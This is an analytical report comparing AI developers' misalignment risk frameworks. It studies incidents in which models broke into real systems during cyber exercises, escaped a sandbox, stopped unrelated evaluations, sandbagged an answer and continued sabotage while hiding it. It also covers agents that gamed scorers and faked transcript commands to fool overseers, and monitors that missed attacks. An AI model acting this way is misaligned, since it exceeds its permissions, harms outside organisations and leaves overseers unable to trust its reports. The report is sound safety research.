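| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low when combined with harm | Low when combined with probability | Low |

Anthropic argues that likelihood multiplied by harm is small for both known and pervasive misalignment, but for different reasons. It has already seen known misalignment, so that argument depends on the harm being minor. The argument about pervasive misalignment depends mainly on it being very unlikely.

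An example with invented numbers shows why the second case matters more. On a scale where a full catastrophe is 100 points of harm, suppose known misalignment is certain to occur and would do 0.01 points of harm, a tenth of which would remain after safeguards. Its expected harm is 1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 points. Suppose pervasive misalignment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing and would do 50 points of harm, half of which would remain after safeguards. Its expected harm is 0.001 × 50 × 0.5 = 0.025 points, 25 times as much, although nobody has ever observed pervasive misalignment. If its probability were 1 in 100, its expected harm would rise to 0.25 points. The total therefore depends most on the probability of pervasive misalignment, which is the hardest number to check. Anthropic's estimate of that probability relies heavily on its claim that its models are unlikely to be good at acting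 covertly.

One further term covers harm outside the eight pathways, and another covers misalignment that someone creates on purpose, for instance by tampering with training data. Anthropic considers both low.

Mowshowitz calls the product an "accounting identity", which is true by definition but hard to use because nobody knows how to measure its parts. This is a fair criticism of the formula as a calculation, especially since its ratings are words, which can't be multiplied. The formula is more useful for locating disagreements. For example, someone who accepts Anthropic's estimate of probability can still dispute its estimate of how much harm would remain after safeguards.

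For reversible harm from use inside the company, that last estimate depends on four steps. According to the forum post, a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of these would probably happen where Anthropic monitors, the company would probably detect at least one, and it would then probably prevent the harm. Even if each step is likely, the conclusion may not be. If each step has an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, there is a 41% chance that all four hold. At 95% for each step, that chance is 81%.

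Detection has already failed once on a large scale. Mowshowitz points out that models in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that there were three incidents of hacking real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records. An evaluation differs from daily work inside the company, but a monitoring system that misses one instance of a problem may miss all the others for the same reason, so having 141,006 chances to notice improved the odds of detection far less than one might expect.

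### Honest mistakes

All these estimates leave out honest mistakes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) counted them, but the April update excluded them from its threat model, and the August report also left them out.

This makes the ratings hard to compare. In February, Anthropic rated the risk "very low but not negligible" using a category that included mistakes. In April, it rated the risk higher, even though the category had narrowed.

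The April update includes some unintended harm, if it "occurs as a side-effect of a misaligned action". Suppose the hospital's agent deletes the backups. If it does so because it misreads a date, the estimate excludes the loss as an honest mistake. If it does so to free up disk space, knowing that the hospital forbids this, the estimate includes the same loss, even though the agent intended no harm.

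Mowshowitz thinks the exclusion makes the threat model too narrow. He cites the events at OpenAI that led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He argues that most of what happened was incidental harm, including damage to OpenAI's training process that could have distorted safety research as badly as deliberate sabotage. But agents that broke into another company's systems in pursuit of a task would probably meet Anthropic's definition of misalignment, so his example is a better argument against looking only for malice than against excluding mistakes.

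He also reports an example from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares that fits the exclusion better. An AI might carelessly set up other agents or train a new model, and so produce a misaligned system without being misaligned itself. The carelessness would be a failure of skill, so an assessor who counted only misalignment would not start paying attention until the misaligned system existed.

Leaving mistakes out of a risk estimate could matter a lot even if ordinary review catches most of them. Suppose that in a million internal tasks, agents disable an important safeguard 10 times by mistake and once through misalignment. Reviewers catch 95% of the mistakes, which nobody is hiding, but only half of the misaligned acts. On average, half a failure of each kind gets past review, so an estimate that left out mistakes would miss half of the remaining harm.

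There are good reasons to assess honest mistakes and misalignment separately, since only a misaligned model might wait to act until the monitor is off. Some safeguards help with both. The April update describes automatic checks that new code follows security rules, which make "mistakes and malice easier to notice". But the separate assessments have to be combined, because a "low" rating for misalignment doesn't cover everything the model might do by itself.

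### From "very low" to "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Axios reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to a news report carried by Webull, Anthropic said its existing arguments would probably still have supported "very low", but it chose the more cautious rating because it had become less certain.

An argument is only as reliable as its assumptions, so it can make sense to keep the argument but change its conclusion. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 if the argument is right and 1 in 1,000 if it is wrong. Someone who is 90% sure of the argument should put the chance at 0.9 × 1/100,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000, or about 11 in 100,000. Almost all of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

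One of Anthropic's arguments was that its results from deliberately training misaligned models suggested normal training was unlikely to produce similar misalignment by accident. According to the forum post, the company became less confident of this after the Hugging Face break-in, which involved another developer's models. The post also says that when the report came out, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the records of a further incident, which involved Mythos 5 and the AI Security Institute.

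The new rating also follows from the report's own structure. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. Mowshowitz notes that this alone would have ruled out an overall rating of "very low". He thinks "low" is right, mostly because so much about the models remains uncertain.

The two labels are easy to confuse. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its document on Mythos 5 and the related model Fable 5, because the summary gave the alignment risk as "low" and the detailed section gave it as "very low". Less than two months later, Anthropic intentionally rated the risk "low".

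### The European Union's list of risk sources

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers more sources of danger than Anthropic's formula does. It lists separately the capabilities, propensities and affordances that can create "systemic risk", or large-scale harm.

The capabilities include carrying out cyberattacks and evading human oversight. The propensities include "misalignment with human intent" and, separately, "lack of performance reliability". The affordances include access to tools, and the same heading also includes how much human oversight a model has and how its developer releases it.

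Because the Code lists reliability separately, an assessor can't dismiss a source of danger just because the model meant well. The Code's entry on misalignment is also broader than Anthropic's definition. An agent that misunderstands a request and deletes the wrong records has not done what its user intended, although a reasonable person might not object to its reasoning. Under the Code, an assessor could classify this as misalignment, unreliability or both. Anthropic's distinction is better for finding the cause, but the Code's overlapping list is less likely to leave the incident unclassified.

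The Code's triggers give priority to capability. Companies that sign it define tiers of risk by what a model can do, and may also include propensities or estimates of risk. They then estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error. Evidence about propensities, safeguards and restricted access can affect that decision.

Listing unreliability as a source of risk doesn't guarantee it will affect the result. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Frequent mistakes by a model in hospital records don't fit well under any of these. The developer would have to identify such mistakes as a separate risk and judge that they could do harm on a large enough scale. The Code's rules on reporting serious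 incidents are less restrictive, since a death or a major disruption to critical infrastructure can count whatever the model's goal was.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also starts from capability. It sets "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

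Good behaviour can still help show that the safeguards are sufficient. To argue that a misaligned model wouldn't cause severe harm, OpenAI could offer evidence that the model can't act on its own, that it applies human values in unfamiliar situations, or that people would catch it. Propensity therefore can't change a model's level, but it can affect what OpenAI allows the model to do. None of the three categories covers ordinary error. The framework also covers only severe harm, described as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most accidents with today's agents are far less serious.

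The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, automated AI research and, more tentatively, misalignment. Even the misalignment level is based on whether a model could reason about its situation well enough to undermine human control, not on whether it has shown any intention of doing so. The company can then argue that monitoring or other safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Assessing ability first makes sense if tests of ability are more trustworthy than tests of aims, though it may do little about a weaker model with a strong tendency to break rules. The framework has no separate level for unreliability.

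xAI, the developer of Grok, took a different approach in its framework of August 2025. It set a limit on a measured propensity, and said that a model should have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a benchmark called MASK before release. MASK first establishes what a model believes, then puts it under pressure to say something else. A model that states a falsehood because it is misinformed has made an error but has not lied, so honest mistakes don't count towards the limit.

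A number like this is easy to check, and a company can't reinterpret it as freely as a word like "low". But this limit was very loose, since a model that lied in 49% of the tests would have passed. PropensityBench also showed that such rates can change a lot when the pressure or the wording changes. A low rate of lying on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model will be honest with its overseers in real work, and it is even weaker if the developer trained the model to do well on that benchmark.

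### Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

The framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Beijing-based Concordia AI published in July 2025 analyses each danger as a combination of deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. For a cyberattack, these might be a poorly defended power company, a criminal group, and a model that can write working attacks. The danger is much smaller if any one of them is missing.

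This resembles the defence analysts' product of capability and intent, with access added. It describes misuse well, and it can also describe loss of control if the threat source is the model's own tendencies. The framework uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits that developers should not cross. Between the two, a developer should strengthen its safeguards and control who can use the model. Beyond a red line, it should suspend development or release.

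The framework names accidents as a type of risk, alongside misuse and loss of control, but in practice accidents have received less attention. When the laboratory tested leading models in 2025, it looked at seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and deception, but not ordinary error.

### The frameworks compared

| Framework | What triggers safeguards | What can lower the assessed risk | Where error without intent counts |
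|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (policy of July 2026, report of August 2026) | Capability; for misalignment, also reliance and access | Inability, lack of propensity, monitoring, restricted access | Outside the misalignment estimate since April 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Capability tiers; propensity and risk estimates optional | Evidence on propensities, safeguards and affordances | Listed as a propensity; serious incidents count whatever the aim |
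| OpenAI (April 2025) | High or Critical capability | Safeguards against misuse; evidence of inability, good values or oversight | No category of its own |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Critical capability levels, including for misalignment | Monitoring and other safeguards | No level of its own |
| xAI (August 2025) | Included a dishonesty rate of 1 in 2 or more on MASK | A lower measured rate of lying | Not counted as dishonesty |
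| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (July 2025) | Yellow and red lines, based on environment, threat source and capability | Weakening any of the three | Named as accident risk, but not among the seven areas tested in 2025 |

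## Whether an AI system's intentions can be known

Most of these frameworks let a developer use evidence of a model's good aims to argue that the remaining risk is low. That argument works only if people can find out what the model's aims are. In July 2026, Anthropic publicly explained why its models had broken into other organisations' computers. About six weeks later, it withdrew the explanation because the company had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

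### Four break-ins and a withdrawn explanation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems without permission. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. In each exercise, a model was given a fictional target, asked to retrieve a secret, and told that it had no internet access. The model did have internet access because of a configuration error.

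Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used a login leaked from one of them to open a security company's database. An internal research model of similar ability lost contact with its target, searched nearby and broke into an unrelated organisation's system. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off access to its target and tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command to stop didn't work, and it then broke into an outside system. Anthropic has studied this last incident less closely than the others.

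On July 30, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew about as closer to operational failures. In their chains of thought, the models often described the real internet as a simulation, and Anthropic took them to believe it. If they did, the attacks were honest mistakes, since the exercise had asked the models to attack a fictional company.

By September, Anthropic thought the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a narrow task. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Under the new interpretation, the break-ins were misalignment rather than honest mistakes. An assessor using Anthropic's August method would therefore have to count them in the risk estimate, though the old interpretation would have excluded them.

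The exercises did give the models some excuse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) noted that a model told it has no internet access may reasonably question whether the systems it reaches are real. The instructions also didn't say which systems were off limits. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". Under the old wording, a model that went online may only have noticed that the statement was wrong, whereas going online under the new wording is disobedience.

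### Changing what the models saw

Anthropic tested its explanation by resampling. Researchers cut off the record of an incident at a chosen point, changed something the model had seen, and had the model continue from there many times. If a model attacked because it thought its target was fake, evidence that the target was real should have stopped it. The method resembles Ward and colleagues' test of intention, but it changes what the model has reason to believe instead of guaranteeing an outcome.

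When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the malicious software, adding signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But its behaviour hardly changed, and it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without those signs.

Stating plainly that the system was live on the public internet worked much better. When the researchers added a line saying so, Mythos 5 never published the software by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Its beliefs therefore had some influence on what it did, but it seems to have needed near certainty that the system was live before it would stop. That is a dangerous standard, because even a small chance of serious harm can be reason enough to stop.

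Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence when it wasn't working on the task. The researchers showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only 1% of its actions.

Momentum may be part of the reason. The model stopped immediately in 90% of runs when a reminder to keep to the named systems was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

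The researchers also paused the record and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. It admitted they might in up to 88% of its answers soon after it decided to publish the software, but almost never by the time it published it. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers called the question a private note that its operators wouldn't read, and 13% of the time otherwise. When it admitted possible harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. These answers can't all be honest reports of what it believed. But Anthropic found no evidence that the model explicitly knew it was being misleading, so it may have misled itself too, in whatever sense a model can.

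The internal research model did more to find out whether the internet was real, running a long series of checks, but it wrongly concluded that it had found a complete replica. It took 31% of the evidence from this period as signs of a real system, while a separate copy judged that 66% pointed that way. Much later, the research model recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of bounds and stopped.

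When the researchers replayed the moment at which the model had stopped, it stopped within ten actions in just 5.5% of runs. Someone who read only the original record would probably have given it credit for stopping. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. If its decisions depend on one another, a run that doesn't stop early might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

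This model's beliefs affected its actions. It never stopped when the researchers made the company look fictitious, and always stopped when they wrote into its reasoning that the company was real. When they gave it a way to abandon an impossible task without penalty, it gave up within four turns of losing its original target in every run. Its main problem may have been that it had no acceptable way to stop.

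Opus 4.7's behaviour depended mainly on whether it believed it had permission. It wrote that the website and its users were real, but assumed that they were part of the exercise. Adding a record showing that the business was years old barely changed how often the model acted against the site, from 69% of runs to 67%. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and in most of those runs the model only read information. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 usually said that it was authorised, but when the researchers asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

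The three models therefore need different treatment. A clear list of permitted systems would probably have stopped Opus 4.7, and a way to give up might have stopped the internal model. Neither would be enough for Mythos 5 if it could find reasons to ignore the limits a few turns later.

Resampling also has weaknesses. The edited record still contains the model's earlier misconduct, which may encourage more misconduct, and other language models graded most of the results. Differences between versions of the same record are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

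Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, the translations gave some sign that it internally represented those surroundings as real. The translations sometimes include made-up content, and Anthropic considers this evidence weak.

### Repeating the incident in a simulation

A few incidents can't establish how often a model would behave this way, so Anthropic built simulated exercises in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outside organisation's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

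That is a large improvement, but the rates are hard to interpret. The automated tester was set up to provoke harmful behaviour, and nobody knows how often models are given impossible tasks with unclear limits in real work.

In every harmful run, the model also said, correctly, that something about its situation was fake. This is a serious problem for tests of intention, because a model that attacks a simulation after correctly recognising it may be no danger to anyone, yet it could get the same score as a model like Mythos 5, which also called the real internet a simulation. The hospital's test with made-up records has the same weakness. If its agent deletes fake backups and explains that they are fake, the hospital still doesn't know how sure the agent would need to be that real backups were fake before deleting them.

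### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The stated motives were more believable in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Two employees of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026) summarises what they found in about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought.

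OpenAI had been testing the agents on hacking tasks in separate environments. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face that grew out of this. In their reasoning, the most common motive for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or shared equipment and passwords.

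The agents had already found a way to cheat on almost any task in the test. They went further because they wrongly predicted that the scorer would fail them for obvious cheating.

There are good reasons to believe this account. OpenAI's agents were describing their own cheating, whereas Mythos 5's talk of simulations excused its behaviour. Their actions also matched their words, as some agents deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer responded. This would be strange if each agent cared only about its own score, so perhaps some had adopted the group's aim.

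The agents also tried to hide what they were doing. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and more than 96 transcripts contained faked commands. According to Greenblatt, all the fakes the investigators saw were trials that were easy to notice, and the agents seldom seemed to want to deceive people. That is only partly reassuring, since a record that hides cheating from a scorer can also hide it from a person. The investigators had to rely on records that agents had tried to alter, although they found no case where an agent had succeeded in changing the originals.

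Not every agent took part in the attack. A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes one that declined because it considered the activity malicious. If the agents that took part knew roughly the same things as those that didn't, missing information can't explain the attack.

The inquiry focused almost entirely on July 7 to 13, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. It therefore provides more evidence of what the agents were trying to do that week than of how they came to want it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate both the motives behind the worst ones and how those motives arose in training.

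### Models that suspect a test

Developers want to know about a model's aims before they release it. Their main difficulty is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports signs of this in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. The company looked for these signs in the model's internal activity, so the figure includes cases where the model wrote nothing about being tested.

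The model was suspicious in 29% of transcripts, which Anthropic thought was low enough, given its other evidence, to say that it understood the model's behaviour reasonably well. The model suspected nothing in the other 71%, so a bad aim would have had a chance to appear there. But this average could be misleading if the model was most suspicious in the most tempting scenarios. Anthropic had also not used the method on earlier models, so it had nothing to compare the figure with.

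The AI Security Institute found that every model it examined could reliably distinguish its test scenarios from real use when asked. This is a capability, whereas the 29% figure measures a propensity, namely how often Mythos Preview became suspicious without prompting. A model with a reason to behave well in tests could presumably use the capability more often. Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in the institute's tests, but the institute couldn't rule out that awareness of the tests had affected their behaviour.

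A model that suspects it is being tested may be more careful in order to pass, or less careful because it thinks nobody can get hurt, as in the simulated break-ins. A test can therefore underestimate or overestimate the danger, and evaluators can't tell which from the score alone. They can partly address this by interfering with the model's internal signs of suspicion and running the test again, as Anthropic did before it let employees use Mythos Preview widely.

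### How training affects the evidence

Developers can also damage the evidence themselves. Anthropic tries not to train on models' chains of thought, in case models learn to hide their real reasoning, but it found that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its training runs. The system card for Mythos Preview says that such an incident could have affected how that model and other recent ones use their reasoning. In its September assessment, Anthropic said it trusted the chain of thought and the models' answers to questions more than its other methods, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That is sensible, but the experience may be less useful if training has changed what models write.

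Training can also give a model an aim that looks just like a good one. Developers usually reward a model when an automatic grader approves of its work, and they try to make the grader approve of what users want. As long as it does, a model that aims to help users behaves the same as one that aims for the grader's approval. In the same way, nobody could tell that the CoinRun agent described earlier was heading for the end of the level, rather than for the coin, until the coin was moved.

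The two aims lead to different behaviour only when the grader and the users want different things. A tester could create such a conflict and see whose wishes the model follows.

Ordinary training can make a model consider whoever judges its work. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one, and discarded three days of training as a result. The system card also reports that in a small number of training episodes, the model reasoned internally about its grader without writing this down. In one case it considered how to disguise its actions from the grader.

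A model's training history can be evidence about its aims. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 in flawed environments that allowed cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the company's released models did. A developer that finds many such flaws in its training has reason to look harder for bad aims, even if the model behaves well in tests.

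### The argument that hidden aims would show

A model could still have a harmful aim that it never reveals. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that this was unlikely because its models lacked strong covert capabilities. According to the forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report defines these as the ability "to intentionally undermine the various oversight mechanisms" that the company relies on.

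Anthropic argues that a model that had a harmful aim and was bad at hiding it would leave evidence somewhere in its training, tests or daily work. Anthropic has looked in all these places, found none, and concludes that such an aim probably isn't there. The forum post sums up this reasoning as "absence of evidence is evidence of absence".

This is reasonable, but its strength depends on how likely Anthropic was to notice. Suppose an assessor starts with a chance p that a model has a harmful hidden aim, and the company's checks would expose such an aim with probability d. If the checks find nothing and never raise false alarms, then

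chance of a hidden aim = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If p, the initial chance that the system has a hidden aim, is 1% and the checks would expose 95% of such aims, a clean record lowers the chance to about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. If the checks would expose only 20%, the chance falls only to 0.8%. The same clean record is therefore reassuring only when the checks would expose most hidden aims.

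The number d depends heavily on how well the model can hide, which is a capability. Anyone who argues that a model's good intentions offset its abilities must first show that it is bad at hiding. This argument, like the inability argument in a safety case, gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic's April update said that Mythos Preview wasn't skilled enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. But the system card reports that an early version was already meaningfully better than its predecessor at completing hidden side-tasks without a monitor noticing.

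Tests of covert capability again raise the question of a model's intentions. A model may score low because it is bad at acting covertly, or because it chose not to show how good it is. Testers can partly address this by comparing the score with the model's performance on ordinary work that needs similar skills. Without such a check, they would have to assume something about the model's intentions to trust a test that is supposed to help reveal them.

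Even a model with little ability to act covertly might do poor work on purpose without being caught, because this takes little skill and is easy to mistake for ordinary error.

The Mythos 5 incident also showed that a model can defeat oversight without trying to. Anthropic checked whether one of its monitoring systems, which reviews records after the event, would have caught the break-in. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, leaving only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

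Anthropic found no attempt by Mythos 5 to conceal evidence, so the incident doesn't prove that the model had strong covert capabilities as the August report defines them. The monitor would still have missed the attack. An argument that models can't intentionally evade oversight doesn't rule out a model evading it through excuses it believes or half believes. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a more everyday version of the problem: models invent nonsensical excuses for stopping work early, and it is hard to tell whether they believe them.

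### Whether many methods can settle it

Redwood Research has criticised an earlier version of the argument, from Anthropic's April update on Mythos Preview. That update concluded that the model had no unknown propensities that would increase the risk, partly because the assessment would probably have detected a consistently misaligned model. Redwood criticises this last step, which it calls the "reliability of the assessment". It also doesn't consider current assessments critical, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. If so, Anthropic could have been right about the risk even if its assessment added little to what people already had reason to believe. An assessment like that would be little help with a later model that people had more reason to think dangerous from the start.

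METR (2026) raised a related objection when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the results. METR also pointed to minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested it might have missed more.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that if a company runs the same tests on many versions of a model during training, and keeps adjusting the model until it passes, then the version it releases is bound to pass. Passing then doesn't show whether the model has learned the intended behaviour or only how to pass the tests. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview partly answers this objection by reporting that, apart from its review of behaviour in training, none of its assessments used the same tools, prompts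 or detailed scenarios as the training did. This makes it less likely that the model learned the tests directly, but the company can still select for a good score when it decides which changes to keep.

The best reply to all these critics is that Anthropic uses several methods with different weaknesses. For Mythos Preview, it examined training records, ran fixed and interactive tests, inspected the model's internal activity, monitored its use inside the company and brought in outside testers. A model that writes misleading reasoning may still reveal something in its internal activity, and one that behaves well in tests may be caught misbehaving in real work when it doesn't recognise a possible test.

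If five methods of detecting a harmful aim each miss it half the time, and their failures are independent, all five will miss it only about 3% of the time. But suppose one in ten models with such an aim could fool all five methods, perhaps by behaving well whenever they might be watched. The chance that all five miss the aim then rises to about 13%, and adding five more methods that these models could also fool would lower it only to about 10%. A new method helps most if it can detect the aim in models that fool the others.

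The September assessment used methods that differ in whether they depend on the model's own account. Reading the chain of thought and questioning the model do, while resampling and the internal tools don't. In Mythos 5's case, the chain of thought alone had led Anthropic to the wrong explanation. Resampling did most to correct it, and the internal tools gave weak support to the same conclusion. When methods like these agree, they provide much better evidence than any number of statements by the model.

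However, Anthropic had also used many methods before it released Mythos 5, and they didn't reveal misalignment this severe. This was probably because Anthropic had never given the model a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether the setting was real. Because the tests never created the conditions in which the problem appeared, they could miss it even if the model hid nothing. Agreement among methods is weak evidence if they all leave out the same situation.

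Anthropic had even compared Mythos 5 with a possibly safer alternative. It had trained one version with extra exercises that rewarded the model for respecting limits and accepting failure, and another without them. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers this a mistake and thinks leaving out the exercises probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

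Anthropic has since added impossible exercises with unclear boundaries to its pre-release tests. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. METR may reach a different view of what Mythos 5 believed, since Anthropic's own researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

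## Whether better behaviour offsets greater capability

Suppose that, after this testing, the hospital is confident that its newest agent breaks rules half as often as its old one. The new agent is also far better with computers, so the hospital lets it run the whole network instead of one set of records. The new agent may be no safer than the old one, even though it behaves better.

In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model "on essentially every dimension we can measure", but also thought that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released.

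To explain how both could be true, Anthropic compared the model to a mountain guide. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless beginner, because clients hire the experienced guide for harder climbs and the guide can take them to the most remote and dangerous places. These trips can add more risk than the guide's care removes.

Anthropic gives three reasons why the same is true of AI. A more capable model can do more harm when it acts on a bad aim or misunderstands a request, especially if it is as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. It often chooses methods that are harder for an ordinary user to follow, so the user is less likely to notice a problem. And because it works well alone, people give it more access and check on it less.

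### Rare but serious failures

Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents while its employees were using Mythos Preview during development. Nearly all of them, including all the most severe, involved earlier versions of the model.

In one test, a simulated user asked an early version of the model to break out of a secured computer and send the researcher a message. It did both, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. The model then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked.

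On another occasion, a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation that was no longer producing useful results. It stopped every similar evaluation that anyone was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. In a third case, an early version got the exact answer to an estimation question by a forbidden method, then reasoned that the answer it submitted shouldn't be too accurate.

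Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its tasks by unacceptable means and had no unrelated hidden goal. It says that every version it used, including the early ones, seemed less risky than the older Opus 4.6 on every assessment that measured propensity alone. It attributes the increase in incidents mainly to wider use of the model, and to a lesser extent to worse behaviour in the early versions.

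The early versions may also have behaved worse than Opus 4.6 in some situations that the tests left out. Anthropic's automated tests were poor at imitating long sessions on networked computers, where this behaviour occurred. Anthropic also spent 24 hours testing the model for signs of misalignment before most employees could use it as an agent, but missed the most worrying behaviour for much the same reason.

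### How much better the model behaved

Anthropic tested the final version in simulated tasks that were hard to finish without side effects, under time pressure and with nobody to ask for help. The model could fail by doing something destructive or by giving up too soon. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card, gives the results for Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's charts.

In a second test, Anthropic took records of real coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. It cut each record off just before that point and had both models choose the next action.

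Outside testers gave two unreleased versions of Mythos Preview a record in which an AI agent had already begun to undermine a safety research project, and checked whether each version would continue undermining it.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated tasks: did something destructive or gave up too soon | 8.2% | 0.8% |
| Replayed coding sessions: did something destructive | 40–48% | 18–25% |
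| Sabotage already begun: continued it | 3% | 7% (12% in an earlier version) |
| When continuing sabotage: actions didn't match written reasoning | 5% | 65% |

Mythos Preview's failure rate was about a tenth of the older model's in the simulated tasks. In the replayed sessions it was about half the older model's, and the size of the improvement depended heavily on which model's records Anthropic used. Both models failed often in these sessions because every record led up to a destructive act, so the rates are weak evidence of how often either model would do damage in ordinary work.

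The sabotage test is an exception to the general improvement. A mismatch between what a model writes and what it does suggests that it is hiding something. If the 65% figure applies to the later version, Mythos Preview continued the sabotage and hid it in about 4.6% of runs, roughly 30 times the 0.15% rate for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview never started such sabotage itself in the testers' other scenarios, so the weakness may be narrow. It matters most when one agent takes over another's work.

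An earlier version also behaved worse than Opus 4.6 in a simulated competition between vending-machine businesses, run by the testing company Andon Labs. The agents were told that only the most profitable would survive. The model turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off its supplies to control the competitor's prices. Opus 4.6 did nothing like this, but it is hard to know whether it was more restrained or just didn't come up with the strategy.

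### The break-even point

How much better a model has to behave depends on how much more harm each failure can do. For a single task,

change in expected harm = change in failure rate × change in harm per failure

If the failure rate halves while the harm from each failure triples, expected harm rises to 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 times what it was. For expected harm to stay the same, the failure rate would have to fall to a third of its old level.

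Suppose people also give the new model twice as many tasks. The total expected harm is then 1/2 × 3 × 2 = 3 times what it was. This doubling matters to a regulator concerned with total harm, but not to someone deciding whether to give the model one more task. The model also does twice as much work, which may be worth the extra risk.

Expected harm also depends on how many failures oversight catches. Suppose reviewers stopped 90% of the old model's failures before they did damage, but stop only 80% of the new model's because its methods are harder to follow. The share that gets through doubles from 10% to 20%, so total expected harm is now six times what it was with the old model. The new model fails half as often as the old one, but it would have to fail one-twelfth as often to bring expected harm back to the old level.

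If the simulated tasks are a good guide, Mythos Preview would be safer overall than Opus 4.6 unless greater harm, wider use and weaker oversight together multiplied the risk by more than about ten. If the replayed sessions are a better guide, the threshold is a factor of about two. Anthropic's conclusion that the risk had risen depends on a judgment about these other factors, since the better test results alone would imply that it had fallen.

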